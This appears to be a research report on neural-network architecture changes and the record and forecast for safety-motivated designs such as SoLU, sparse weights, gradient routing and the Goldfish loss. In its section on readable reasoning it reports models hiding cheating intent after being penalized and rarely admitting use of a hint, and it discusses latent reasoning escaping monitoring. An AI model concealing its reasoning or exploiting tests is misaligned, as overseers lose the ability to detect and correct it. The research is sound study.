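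Large lookup tables are back in three of the 34 models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has one with 196 billion parameters, LongCat-2.5 has about 135 billion parameters in such tables, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 51 billion. LongCat and Qwen use the last few tokens of the text to find entries, which is simpler than product key memory's search for the closest matches.

### Gains that grow with compute

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) asked whether improvements save a constant share of compute or a growing one. If an old method uses compute C and a new one reaches the same result with C / f(C), the gain is f(C), so a gain of 2 means the new method needs half as much compute.

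Whether f grows depends on how steeply each method's loss falls. If the reducible part of the loss is a · C^(−α) for the old method and b · C^(−β) for the new one, then:

f(C) is proportional to C^(1 − α/β)

If the exponents α and β are equal, the gain is the same at every size. If α is 80% of β, the gain grows with compute C as C^0.2, so a thousandfold increase in compute makes the gain four times as large.

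Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs, modern transformers, and transformers with older activations, normalization, position encodings and learning rate schedules. The two kinds of transformer had nearly the same scaling exponent, so the newer components improved compute efficiency by a roughly constant factor across scales. Most of the individual changes they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers grew as the loss fell, from 7.9 times at a fairly high loss to 29 times at a lower one, and they extrapolate it to about 77 times at 2017 compute levels.

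They then estimate a total gain of 3,360 times by 2023. Switching from LSTMs to transformers contributes a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data contributes 3.7. That leaves only about 2.6 for everything else they included:

3,360 / (352 × 3.7) ≈ 2.6

The totals are uncertain because they extrapolate from experiments on transformers with at most 29 million parameters to far larger training runs. The comparison between exponents is more reliable, and it matches the results for activations and normalization, where no gain has been shown to grow with compute.

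A component can therefore last even if its gain does not grow with scale. SwiGLU and RMSNorm became standard with small, roughly constant gains, since even a 5% saving is valuable in a very expensive training run. But replacing a whole architecture may require a gain that grows with scale, which small tests miss most easily because they measure it where it is smallest.

### Do the gains add up?

Large models use many of these changes together, while most tests add one at a time to a baseline. Working at JPMorgan Chase, Sengupta (2026) tested combinations in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* The baseline was a language model with 51 million parameters that already had SwiGLU, RMSNorm and QK-Norm. Switching five other changes on or off gives 32 combinations, and Sengupta trained a balanced selection of 16, with two random seeds each.

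In this design, each change is on in half of the runs and off in the other half. The difference between the average results of the two halves measures how much the change helps across many combinations of the other changes.

| Change | Average effect on loss |
|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | −0.098 |
| Muon | −0.051 |
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid | −0.037 |
| Extra normalization (sandwich layout) | −0.019 |
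| Gated attention | +0.002 |

Effects smaller than about 0.004 could be noise, so four of the five changes clearly helped. The benefit of the experts is hard to interpret because they tripled the total number of parameters while keeping the number active for each token about the same.

The gains mostly added up, and the model with all five changes had the lowest loss of the 16 combinations with both seeds. Some gains overlapped. The published effects imply that Muon lowered the loss by about 0.063 in models with ordinary attention but only 0.038 in the hybrids. Extra normalization and experts helped each other, with normalization lowering the loss by about 0.031 in models with experts and 0.008 in those without. These figures assume that interactions among three or more changes are negligible, because an experiment that runs only half of the possible combinations can't separate those interactions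 from interactions between pairs.

Gundlach and colleagues found more overlap between gains than Sengupta did. Multiplying the gains from their separate tests gives a predicted total gain of 21.7 times over the LSTM, but the combined model achieved only 7.9 times. They mostly tested different changes from Sengupta, so both results can be right.

Gated attention is the clearest example of how testing changes one at a time can mislead. When Sengupta added it alone to the baseline, the loss fell by 0.019, several times the usual variation between seeds, but the gain disappeared when averaged over the combinations. Another change probably supplied the same benefit, though the experiment can't identify which. Sengupta also narrowed the feed-forward layers to offset the gate's added parameters, so a gate without that cut might still help.

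All of these results come from small models trained on about six tokens per parameter. None of the tests used long texts, and no run was long enough to show the loss spikes that gated attention may prevent. The results are good evidence that the gate adds little to early learning, but they provide almost no evidence about why 12 of the 19 large models released since July use it.

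## What happened to changes proposed for safety?

Developers adopt most new components to save memory, stabilize training or lower the loss. A safety-motivated change offers a benefit that standard benchmarks don't measure, such as letting people understand a network or delete dangerous knowledge from it. Any performance it loses or extra compute it needs is called its alignment tax. Of the eight changes discussed below, only the Goldfish loss, which limits memorization, is known to have been used to train a released language model with tens of billions of parameters. Two others had problems as models grew, and most of the rest have no published test at that size.

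### Activations that are easier to interpret

To explain a language model, researchers often start with the neurons, which are the individual outputs of a feed-forward layer's activation function. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, describe an activation function that Anthropic designed to discourage this:

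SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The softmax covers all the neurons in a layer, so strong ones suppress weak ones. A concept with its own neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), comes out almost unchanged, but one spread over four neurons, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25).

Used alone, SoLU made models perform like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. Adding an extra LayerNorm after the activation restored the lost performance. With it, SoLU models of up to 50 billion parameters matched ordinary models of 0.95 to 1.05 times their size and trained less than 1% more slowly.

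To measure the benefit, evaluators spent a minute or two on each neuron, without knowing which model it came from, looking for a single concept that explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the share was 42% with SoLU and 33% without. With 60 neurons from each version, the difference is about five neurons, which could easily be chance.

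The extra LayerNorm also weakened the case for SoLU in the smaller models. SoLU shrinks patterns that are spread over many neurons, but the normalization enlarges them again, so the network can still use superposition in its weaker activations. Elhage and colleagues found signs of this and warned that people who looked only at SoLU's output could miss the features hidden this way and think they understood everything. Anthropic later lost confidence in the measure itself, because a neuron's strongest activations are a poor guide to its weaker ones. The company doesn't publish the architecture of its Claude models, so outsiders can't tell whether any use SoLU.

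A simpler option is the bilinear layer, a gated layer without an activation function, which appeared in the 2021 re-evaluation as LiGLU. Lee Sharkey proposed bilinear layers for interpretability in 2023 because each output is a fixed sum of products of inputs. For example, if one path computes x₁ + x₂ and the other x₁ − x₂, the output is always their product, x₁² − x₂². Researchers can therefore use the weights alone to find which inputs interact.

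Bilinear layers seem to reduce performance only slightly, since LiGLU's loss in that test was higher than SwiGLU's by only about as much as loss typically varies between random seeds. But that test measured only performance, and the interpretability research has mostly used image classifiers and small language models. Bilinear layers may sacrifice the least performance of the changes in this group, but no known test has measured their safety benefit in a model as large as the leading ones.

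### Taking normalization out afterwards

LayerNorm makes a network harder to analyse because it divides each vector by a number that depends on all its entries. The effect of one attention head therefore depends on what every other component added. Training without normalization usually works badly, but Stefan Heimersheim showed in 2024 that LayerNorm can be removed from a trained model. He replaced the LayerNorm layers of GPT-2 small with fixed scaling, a few at a time, while fine-tuning the model. The loss rose by about 0.05. Baroni and colleagues extended the method in 2025 to GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and the loss rose by 0.03.

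Without LayerNorm, researchers could calculate exactly how much each component contributed directly to a prediction. Another common method, which estimates the effect of changing a component, did not become significantly more accurate.

A rise of 0.03 is a small drawback in a research copy but a large one in a product. On the AdamW curve used earlier to calculate speedups for 300-million-parameter models, it is equivalent to training on about 35% less data. The figure would differ for GPT-2 XL, but developers often adopt components for smaller gains.

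### Networks with almost no connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried a more radical change in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained transformers in which most weights are zero. After each AdamW step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained. Each neuron has so few connections that the network has little room to spread a concept across many neurons.

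The models were trained on Python code and tested on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm removed parts of the network until only a small circuit that could still do the task remained. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another identifies its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

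The analysis also predicted that one model would make mistakes on long lists. To tell whether a list is nested, the model averages a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text, so a long list should dilute the signal. The model did make these mistakes, and similarly capable dense models failed in the same way.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar capability. Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to train interpretable frontier models this way, and they struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. They see the method mainly as a way to study small models, or narrow behaviours of large ones.

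An outside replication from Anthropic's fellowship programme, *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, also found smaller circuits in sparse models on two of three tasks and a weaker effect on the third. But it showed that the pruning algorithm can find circuits that the full model doesn't use. On a nonsense task, where the correct word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, a circuit of about 30 nodes was right more than 95% of the time. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about ten nodes.

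This is a problem with the pruning algorithm and doesn't show that sparse training fails. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) offers separate support. It found individual explanations for a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models, far more than in a dense model.

### Built-in concepts

A concept layer makes a model express its predictions through units with assigned or identifiable meanings. If a unit for "legal language" adds 2 to the score of the word "plaintiff", a user can see that contribution and switch it off. The Backpack language model, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives each word several vectors for different senses and predicts the next word from a weighted sum of those vectors. It needed 170 million parameters to match the loss of a standard model with 124 million, which is 37% more.

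In February 2026, the start-up Guide Labs released a much larger example, Steerling-8B, with 8 billion parameters. It uses both concepts that people labelled and concepts learned in training. A further path carries whatever the concepts don't capture, so it could hide important features, much as SoLU's extra LayerNorm did. Guide Labs says the model has about 90% of the capability of existing models. This comparison doesn't isolate how much capability is lost to the concept-based design, because the models also differ in their training data and other design choices.

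### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Gradient routing controls where a network stores what it learns, so that developers can later delete part of it. The method in *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) blocks some of the training signal so that chosen text changes only chosen parameters. In one experiment, the researchers directed what a model learned from predicting "California" into a single entry of its internal vectors. Related words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that entry, although the researchers had not routed them.

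Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. It gives gradient routing an advantage over data filtering, in which developers remove dangerous texts before training. If a dangerous text goes unrecognized, filtering has no effect on it, but gradient routing may still lead the network to store much of its content in the removable part.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. They reserve a few attention heads and feed-forward neurons in every block for the knowledge they want to remove, and train on three kinds of text:

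| Text | Treatment during training |
|---|---|
| Labelled as dangerous | Updates only the reserved parameters |
| Labelled as harmless | The model works with the reserved parameters switched off |
| Unlabelled | Normal training |

The method sets the reserved parameters to zero after training. One test used it to remove biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. At any given level of general performance, the model had less biology knowledge than models trained on filtered data. It needed 6% more compute to reach the same general performance.

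They also tested how quickly further training could restore the biology knowledge. A model that had gone through RMU, an unlearning method applied after ordinary training, needed 13 million tokens to recover. The model with masked gradients needed 92 million, the same as a model trained on strictly filtered data. Shone and Dunlap (2026) offer an explanation in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, where most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

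Anthropic developed the idea further in GRAM (Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules), which aims to replace several separately filtered models with one training run. A company could switch on an advanced biology module for approved laboratories and leave it off for everyone else. GRAM matched data filtering at all seven model sizes Anthropic tested, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The gap between having a module on and off grew with model size, which is encouraging because many gains in this field shrink as models get larger.

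The removable abilities may take a lot of compute to train. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* describes a closely related method and reports a compute efficiency of 30% on them. At that rate, a developer would need about 3.3 times as much compute to bring a restricted subject to the level of an ordinary model, though only restricted subjects would need the extra compute.

Researchers have also applied gradient routing to Qwen3-32B, an already trained model with 32 billion parameters. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) adds two small branches to each layer, fine-tunes the model on legitimate solutions to computer tasks and on solutions that exploit flaws in the tests, and then removes the branch meant for exploits. Fine-tuning is a much easier setting than pretraining, so this doesn't show that the method would work when pretraining a model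 of that size.

Most of this work comes from an overlapping group of researchers. Cloud co-wrote both the original paper and the masking study, and several of the other researchers work at Anthropic. The results are consistent, but no independent group is known to have repeated them. It is also not publicly known whether any Claude model uses the method.

### The Goldfish loss

Language models can reproduce passages from their training data word for word, which creates privacy and copyright problems. The Goldfish loss, from Hans and colleagues (2024), leaves some tokens out of the loss:

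loss = −(1/N) · Σ gᵢ · ln p(tokenᵢ)

Here gᵢ is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for any other, and N is the number of tokens that are not skipped. The model still receives the skipped tokens as input but isn't trained to predict them. A calculation based on the preceding tokens determines which to skip, so the same tokens are skipped every time a passage appears. Random skipping wouldn't work, because the model would learn every token after enough repetitions.

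Suppose training skips one token in 50, and the model predicts a skipped token correctly 30% of the time. A 500-token passage has about ten skipped tokens, so the chance of reproducing it exactly is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. The protection is weaker when copies of a text differ slightly. A changed word or line break can change which tokens training skips, so the model may learn the whole passage from several versions.

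Hernández-Cano and colleagues used a variant of this loss to train Apertus, the open Swiss model. The variant strongly suppressed word-for-word recall, even of passages the model had seen 128 times, and they report that benchmark performance held up. The Apertus team had not invented the loss, so this counts as both outside confirmation and adoption.

The Goldfish loss had two advantages over the other proposals. It changes only which tokens count toward the loss, and it helps limit memorization, a problem developers already have. The Apertus team wanted to comply with the data provisions of the EU's AI Act, so limiting memorization had a legal benefit as well as an ethical one.

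### Adversarial training

Small changes to an image, too small for people to notice, can make a classifier give the wrong answer. Adversarial training prepares the network for them by searching for the most harmful change δ at every step and training on the result:

minimize the average of: maximum over small δ of loss(x + δ)

In a well-known study from 2017, Madry and colleagues used seven search steps for each update, which takes roughly eight times as much compute as ordinary training. These are their results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs:

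| Training | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |

The network became far more robust to attack but lost eight percentage points of accuracy on normal images. By 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues had reduced this loss, largely by using far more compute. Their much larger networks, trained with many artificial images, reached about 94% accuracy on normal images and 74% under attack.

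Adversarial training has held up, but most published defences that independent researchers tested failed, including all 13 that Tramèr and colleagues re-evaluated in 2020. Language model developers use a looser version of adversarial training when they fine-tune models on prompts that caused bad behaviour, but this doesn't change the architecture or the pretraining.

### The record so far

For each change, the table gives the highest level of survival at which the safety benefit itself reappeared. It therefore doesn't count the good loss that bilinear layers achieved in the 2021 re-evaluation.

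| Change | Largest published test | Alignment tax | Highest level | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish loss | 70 billion parameters | No clear loss on benchmarks | Adopted | Too recent to judge retention |
| Adversarial training | Image classifiers | 8 points of accuracy and about 8 times the compute in 2017 | Transfers | Works, but costs a lot |
| Sparse weights | Tens of millions of nonzero parameters | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | Replicates, in part | Tested, and too expensive to scale |
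| SoLU with LayerNorm | 50 billion | None measured | None | Benefit mostly gone at 50 billion; current use undisclosed |
| Gradient routing and its successors | 5 billion in pretraining | 6% more compute in one test | None | Not tested at leading scale; current use undisclosed |
| Concept layers | 8 billion | 37% more parameters in one small model | None | Not tested at leading scale |
| LayerNorm removal | 1.5 billion | 0.03 to 0.05 in loss | None | Not tested at leading scale |
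| Bilinear layers | Small models | 0.009 in loss against SwiGLU | None | Not tested at leading scale |

Only SoLU and sparse weights count as failures at scale. SoLU lost most of its measured benefit, though it still added little compute. Sparse weights gave a clear benefit but required an infeasible amount of compute. The four changes in the last rows have not failed, but they have not yet had the independent tests, or been used in the very large models, that would show whether they work.

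### Are special architectures necessary?

Several groups argued in 2026 that ordinary networks are easier to understand than the designers of SoLU and sparse transformers had assumed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped produce some of the early evidence for superposition and now thinks the field misread it.

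The most relevant evidence for architecture comes from InceptionV1, an old image classifier. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with ordinary improvements meant to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and data the same, and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. If language models behave similarly, changes that developers adopt for performance may also improve interpretability, without reducing performance.

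Other research supports part of this claim. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to extract concepts. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), part of Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about who wrote a Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

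There are still good reasons to pursue special architectures. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that removing the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations raised a model's loss by 2.9%. They call this increase modest, but SwiGLU's entire advantage over ReLU in the 2021 test was 2.7%. The weak activations evidently contribute to the model's performance, and SoLU's hidden features were also found among them.

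The number of neurons matters too. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Nobody can follow 286,000 neurons at once without automated help, even if each has a clear meaning.

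Understanding neurons also doesn't explain the connections between them. An article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread argues that even perfectly clear features would share limited space in the residual stream, so some would appear strongly connected even though they never interact in practice. This fits the finding that individual weights are much easier to explain in sparse models.

The new results weaken the case for SoLU-like activations, because ordinary models may already provide the main benefit of these activations. Sparse models are still useful as research tools. The results have little bearing on gradient routing, the Goldfish loss or adversarial training, which address different problems.

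### Readable reasoning, a default worth keeping

Most leading models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. Developers adopted this because it improves the answers, so they gained a way to monitor the reasoning without giving up performance. Written reasoning has already reached the fifth level used in this report, but there is a risk that something more efficient will replace it.

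Written reasoning is useful for monitoring because an ordinary transformer can do only a limited number of steps without it. An 80-layer model can run a chain of dependent calculations at most 80 layers long before it has to write a token and continue from there. A loop that runs the middle 40 layers twice raises the limit to 120, and one that runs them 50 times raises it to 2,040. The published loops of late 2026 run only two or three times.

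Latent reasoning could remove the text altogether. In Coconut, a method that Hao and colleagues at Meta introduced in 2024, the model feeds its last internal vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. After 1,000 such steps, an 80-layer model would have run 80,000 layers in sequence without writing anything. A vector can also hold far more information than a token, which carries at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold up to 65,536.

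The results in Coconut were too mixed to make a strong case for replacing written reasoning with latent reasoning. On grade-school mathematics, a small model scored 34.1% with latent reasoning and 42.9% with written reasoning. On a logic test that rewards exploring several paths, it scored 97.0% with latent reasoning and 77.5% with written reasoning. If latent reasoning clearly performed better or used less compute in large models, keeping written reasoning would carry an alignment tax equal to the performance or compute savings a developer gave up.

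Readable reasoning can also become less useful without any change to the architecture. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that when they penalized a model for thinking about cheating, it learned to hide its intent and continued to cheat. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint in an Anthropic test the same year, it mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. Readable reasoning is therefore an imperfect safeguard, but it lets people catch some misbehaviour they would otherwise miss.

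Better tools for reading neurons might compensate for some of the lost text, and people would need them most for fully recurrent models. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, expects at least some of Goodfire's methods to work on companies' unpublished designs, but perhaps only until fully recurrent models become the norm.

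## How can the record be used to forecast safety-motivated changes?

A useful forecast needs a precisely defined event. Here, the event occurs if a developer uses a safety-motivated change in a large released model, later generations keep the change, and its safety benefit is still present at that size. An activation function that stays in use after its safety benefit has faded would not count.

The probability of this event is a product of four factors, where the bar means "given that":

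P(retained) = P(replicates) × P(holds at scale | replicates) × P(adopted | holds at scale) × P(retained | adopted)

Transfer to other code and tasks counts here as part of replication.

Each factor is the pass rate among only the changes that passed the previous stage. In the 2026 re-evaluation, two of 19 changes had significant gains at 1.2 billion parameters, and one of those two also trained stably at 3 billion. The second factor is 1/2, so the product is 2/19 × 1/2 = 1/19, or about 5%. Using 1/19 as the second factor would count the early failures twice and give 0.6%.

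The probability of passing every stage also falls faster than people expect as stages are added. Someone who gives each of the four stages a 70% chance should give passing all four a 24% chance.

### Rates from few cases

With so few cases, raw shares can be absurd. If none of the 19 changes had passed, the raw share would be 0%, although nobody would conclude that success is impossible. A common remedy is to treat the unknown rate as a Beta distribution, which assigns a plausibility to every value between 0% and 100%. Starting from Beta(0.5, 0.5) amounts to adding half a success and half a failure to the data:

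mean = (successes + 0.5) / (cases + 1)

Two successes in 19 give an estimate of 2.5/20, or 12.5%, and one success gives 1.5/20, or 7.5%. The table also includes two other counts that matter for safety.

| What counts as success | Count | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant gain at 1.2 billion parameters | 2 of 19 | 12.5% | 2.3% to 30% |
| The same, and stable training at 3 billion | 1 of 19 | 7.5% | 0.6% to 22% |
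| No clear loss of accuracy at 1.2 billion | 13 of 19 | 67.5% | 46% to 86% |
| Safety change with known use in a released language model of tens of billions of parameters | 1 of 8 | 16.7% | 1.4% to 45% |

The intervals are wide because one or two successes can easily occur by luck. If the true rate were 12.5%, a new set of 19 proposals would produce no successes about 8% of the time, one to four about 84%, and five or more about 8%. Halving an interval's width takes roughly four times as many cases.

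The real uncertainty is larger still, because the calculation treats the 19 changes as independent, when four of them include QK-Norm and all share a baseline. The estimate also depends on the statistical rule, which for the count of two was the Bonferroni correction. Zhao and colleagues also applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of discoveries that are false, rather than the chance of making any false discovery. Under that rule, five changes had significant gains, and the mean rises to 27.5%.

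### Which past cases are relevant?

Most of the 19 changes were meant to improve performance, and developers keep such changes for their gains. A safety-motivated change has to deliver its safety benefit without hurting performance much. The relevant rate for forecasting whether it will avoid that harm is the 67.5% in the table, not 12.5%.

Developers may also keep a safety change for reasons that no performance test measures:

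- Regulation can require the benefit. The Apertus team chose the Goldfish loss partly to comply with the EU's AI Act.
- A company that fears lawsuits may want evidence that it took precautions.
- Customers such as hospitals or banks may pay more for a model whose decisions they can inspect.
- A laboratory may commit itself to a safeguard as a matter of policy.

Only regulation has a documented case among the components covered so far.

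There are also reasons to expect safety changes to do worse than performance changes. A competitor that skips the safeguard can use the saved compute to build a better model. Developers redesign their networks often, and someone has to argue for keeping a component each time. MiniMax dropped Lightning Attention after one generation even though it saved compute. A company can also revise its policy when a safeguard becomes inconvenient.

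Even regulation does more to preserve a property than to preserve the particular component that provides it. A law against reproducing copyrighted text would give developers a reason to limit memorization, but they could do that without the Goldfish loss, by removing duplicate texts or filtering the output. The forecast probability that a component stays in use should therefore be lower than the probability that the property it provides does.

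Forecasts are best made with different evidence for different stages. The performance record helps predict whether a change will damage a network and whether results from small tests will hold in large ones. It is of little use for predicting whether a company will accept downsides for the sake of safety, so adoption needs a separate estimate, based on who wants the benefit and who bears the downsides.

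### An activation function that costs 2% more compute

Suppose a research group publishes a replacement for SwiGLU that makes neurons easier to interpret and adds 2% to the compute for training and use. All the percentages in the next table are assumptions. The last column shows the final forecast when one stage varies and the others stay at their central values.

| Stage | Low (assumed) | Central (assumed) | High (assumed) | Resulting forecast |
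|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicates | 30% | 50% | 70% | 0.9% to 2.1% |
| Holds at scale | 30% | 50% | 70% | 0.9% to 2.1% |
| Adopted | 3% | 10% | 25% | 0.5% to 3.8% |
| Retained | 40% | 60% | 80% | 1.0% to 2.0% |

The central forecast is:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 1.5%

The estimated chance of replication is only 50% because measures of interpretability have been unreliable. Anthropic, for example, lost confidence in the measure it had used for SoLU. The evidence on scale is mixed, since SoLU's advantage shrank in the largest model while the effect of gradient routing grew with model size. Curves fitted to small models would not resolve this uncertainty. One such curve predicted that Muon would fall slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters, but Muon roughly matched or beat AdamW in a later test at 30 billion.

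Of the seven activation and normalization changes adopted in large models early enough to judge whether they lasted, six are still in use. That is a higher retention rate than the 60% assumed for a change with a small drawback. The assumed rate is lower because those seven changes also improved performance or stability.

Setting every stage to its low value gives 0.1%, and setting them all high gives 9.8%. If the four errors are independent, they are unlikely to all be in the same direction, and combining them on a logarithmic scale gives a more reasonable range of about 0.4% to 4%.

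The forecast is most sensitive to adoption, because its assumed values differ by a factor of eight, while those of the other inputs differ by about a factor of two. More laboratory experiments would barely narrow the range for adoption, because the uncertainty is about whether companies would adopt a change.

The table describes a world without outside pressure. Now suppose that a law or a large group of customers demands inspectable models. Assume that this raises adoption to 60% and retention to 90%:

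0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 13.5%

If the assumed chance of such pressure is 10%, the overall forecast is:

0.9 × 1.5% + 0.1 × 13.5% = 2.7%

Half of that total comes from the unlikely scenario. If the chance of pressure were 30%, the forecast would be 5.1%. The likelihood of regulation can therefore matter more than any re-evaluation result for a safety change that adds little overhead.

### A sparse network that costs 100 times more

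The weight-sparse transformers described earlier need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary ones. Take the lower figure and ask whether a developer will build a leading general-purpose model this way. These probabilities are again assumptions:

- 80% that the interpretability benefit replicates, since an outside group has already confirmed part of it
- 5% that the benefit holds in a large model at a cost someone could pay
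- 1% that a developer then adopts it
- 40% that later generations keep it

The product is 0.016%, or about one in 6,000. More generous assumptions of 90%, 15%, 5% and 60% give 0.4%. More pessimistic assumptions of 60%, 1%, 0.1% and 20% give about one in a million. Adoption again has the widest range, a factor of 50. These estimates are imprecise, but all are well below 1%.

The forecast for the sparse version depends on its compute multiple. At a multiple of 100, the sparse version of a training run assumed to cost $100 million would cost $10 billion. Researchers would have to halve the multiple six and a half times to bring it down to 1.1. At an assumed rate of one halving a year, that would take until about 2033, and improvements that also help ordinary networks would not count. At a multiple of 1.1, the forecast would approach the one for the activation function.

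Small sparse models are far more likely to last as research tools, but that is a different event from the one forecast here.

### Biased samples, copied decisions and an unusual year

The 2026 re-evaluation covered only changes already tested at half a billion parameters or more, so its survival rates are too optimistic for safety proposals, such as bilinear layers, that have been tested only in small experiments.

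Biases could make the rate of one in eight for safety changes too low or too high. Closed companies may use safety changes without saying so, which would make the true rate higher. But the eight are among the best-known proposals, and the Goldfish loss is well known partly because Apertus used it. Counting every published safety-motivated architecture would lower the rate.

Copying is a further problem. If n decisions have an average correlation ρ with each other, they carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

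n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Twelve of the 34 large models from 2026 use sparse attention. If we assume a correlation of 0.5 between those 12 adoptions, they provide about as much evidence as two independent ones.

Copying also affects the chance that any developer adopts a change, and how many do so if any do. Suppose ten developers each have a 3% chance of adopting a safety change. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one adopts it is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26%. If nine copy the tenth, the chance is only 3%, but all ten would then adopt it. Persuading one influential developer matters much more in the second case.

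Model architectures also changed rapidly in 2026. Gated attention, for example, was rare in new large models in the first half of the year and common in the second. Companies are investing in the search for new designs. Huxiu's *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026) reports that Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the transformer and proposed SwiGLU, left Google in June to lead architecture research at OpenAI. One appointment is only weak evidence, but it is consistent with this trend.

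Adoption rates from calmer years may therefore be too low for 2027. But developers who adopt new components quickly may also discard them quickly. If we assume that the burst doubles the interpretable activation's chance of adoption to 20% and cuts retention from 60% to 40%, the forecast rises only from 1.5% to 2.0%.

### Can people or models predict the results?

Some of the assumed numbers concern experiments that nobody has run. Better predictions of research results could improve them.

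*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a system could tell, from descriptions of two competing ideas in the same conference paper, which had won on more benchmarks. The system combined a GPT-4.1 model, fine-tuned on 6,000 earlier pairs, with a search tool for older papers. It chose correctly for 77% of 1,585 pairs. Twenty-five researchers also judged 45 pairs, with five votes on each. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%).

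The small comparison shows that experts find the task hard, but it is weak evidence about how far ahead the system is. Random guessing would get at least 29 of 45 right about 4% of the time. GPT-4.1's score of 51.9% may reflect some knowledge, even though models without fine-tuning were reported to be no better than chance. Each model answered twice, with the order of the ideas swapped, and inconsistent answers counted as wrong, so a model that guessed independently each time would have scored 25%.

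A bigger limitation is that the correct answers came from the papers, so the system learned to predict which method a paper reports as better. Reported gains often shrink when others test them. A smaller test avoided this problem by using unpublished ideas for prompting language models. Recruited researchers had implemented the ideas, spending an average of 103 hours on each. The system was right on 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%), and random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

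*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) provides evidence that fine-tuning helps. Small models trained on leaderboard results matched or beat leading models at the same kind of comparison. However, the study covers only language processing, and any errors in the leaderboards carry over to its results.

The most relevant test for components is in *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), by Wang, Liu and colleagues at Amazon and several universities. They collected 2,653 experiments on changes to architectures, optimizers, data and other parts of a training setup, and asked Claude Opus 5 to predict the result of each new change. Without past results, the rank correlation between predicted and actual results averaged 0.51 across five setups, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relationship. With records from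 the same setup, the average rose to 0.77.

Records from other setups also helped, raising the average from 0.63 to 0.73 in a separate test on five pretraining setups. On one setup, the weakest of 13 models, when given records, ranked changes slightly better than the strongest did without them. These results are a good reason to publish failed experiments.

One example shows the reference-class problem. Variants of Muon had mostly improved results in other setups, so a simple method that averages similar cases predicted that a new variant would improve results by 0.018 bits per byte of text. Instead, it worsened them by 0.036. The new setup already used Muon, so the variant had a stronger baseline to beat. Even without past records, the language model predicted that results would worsen by 0.035, because it took the baseline into account.

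All the pretraining tests used models with 100 to 190 million parameters, and none measured a safety benefit. They could therefore help estimate whether a change damages a small network, but not whether its benefit holds at scale.

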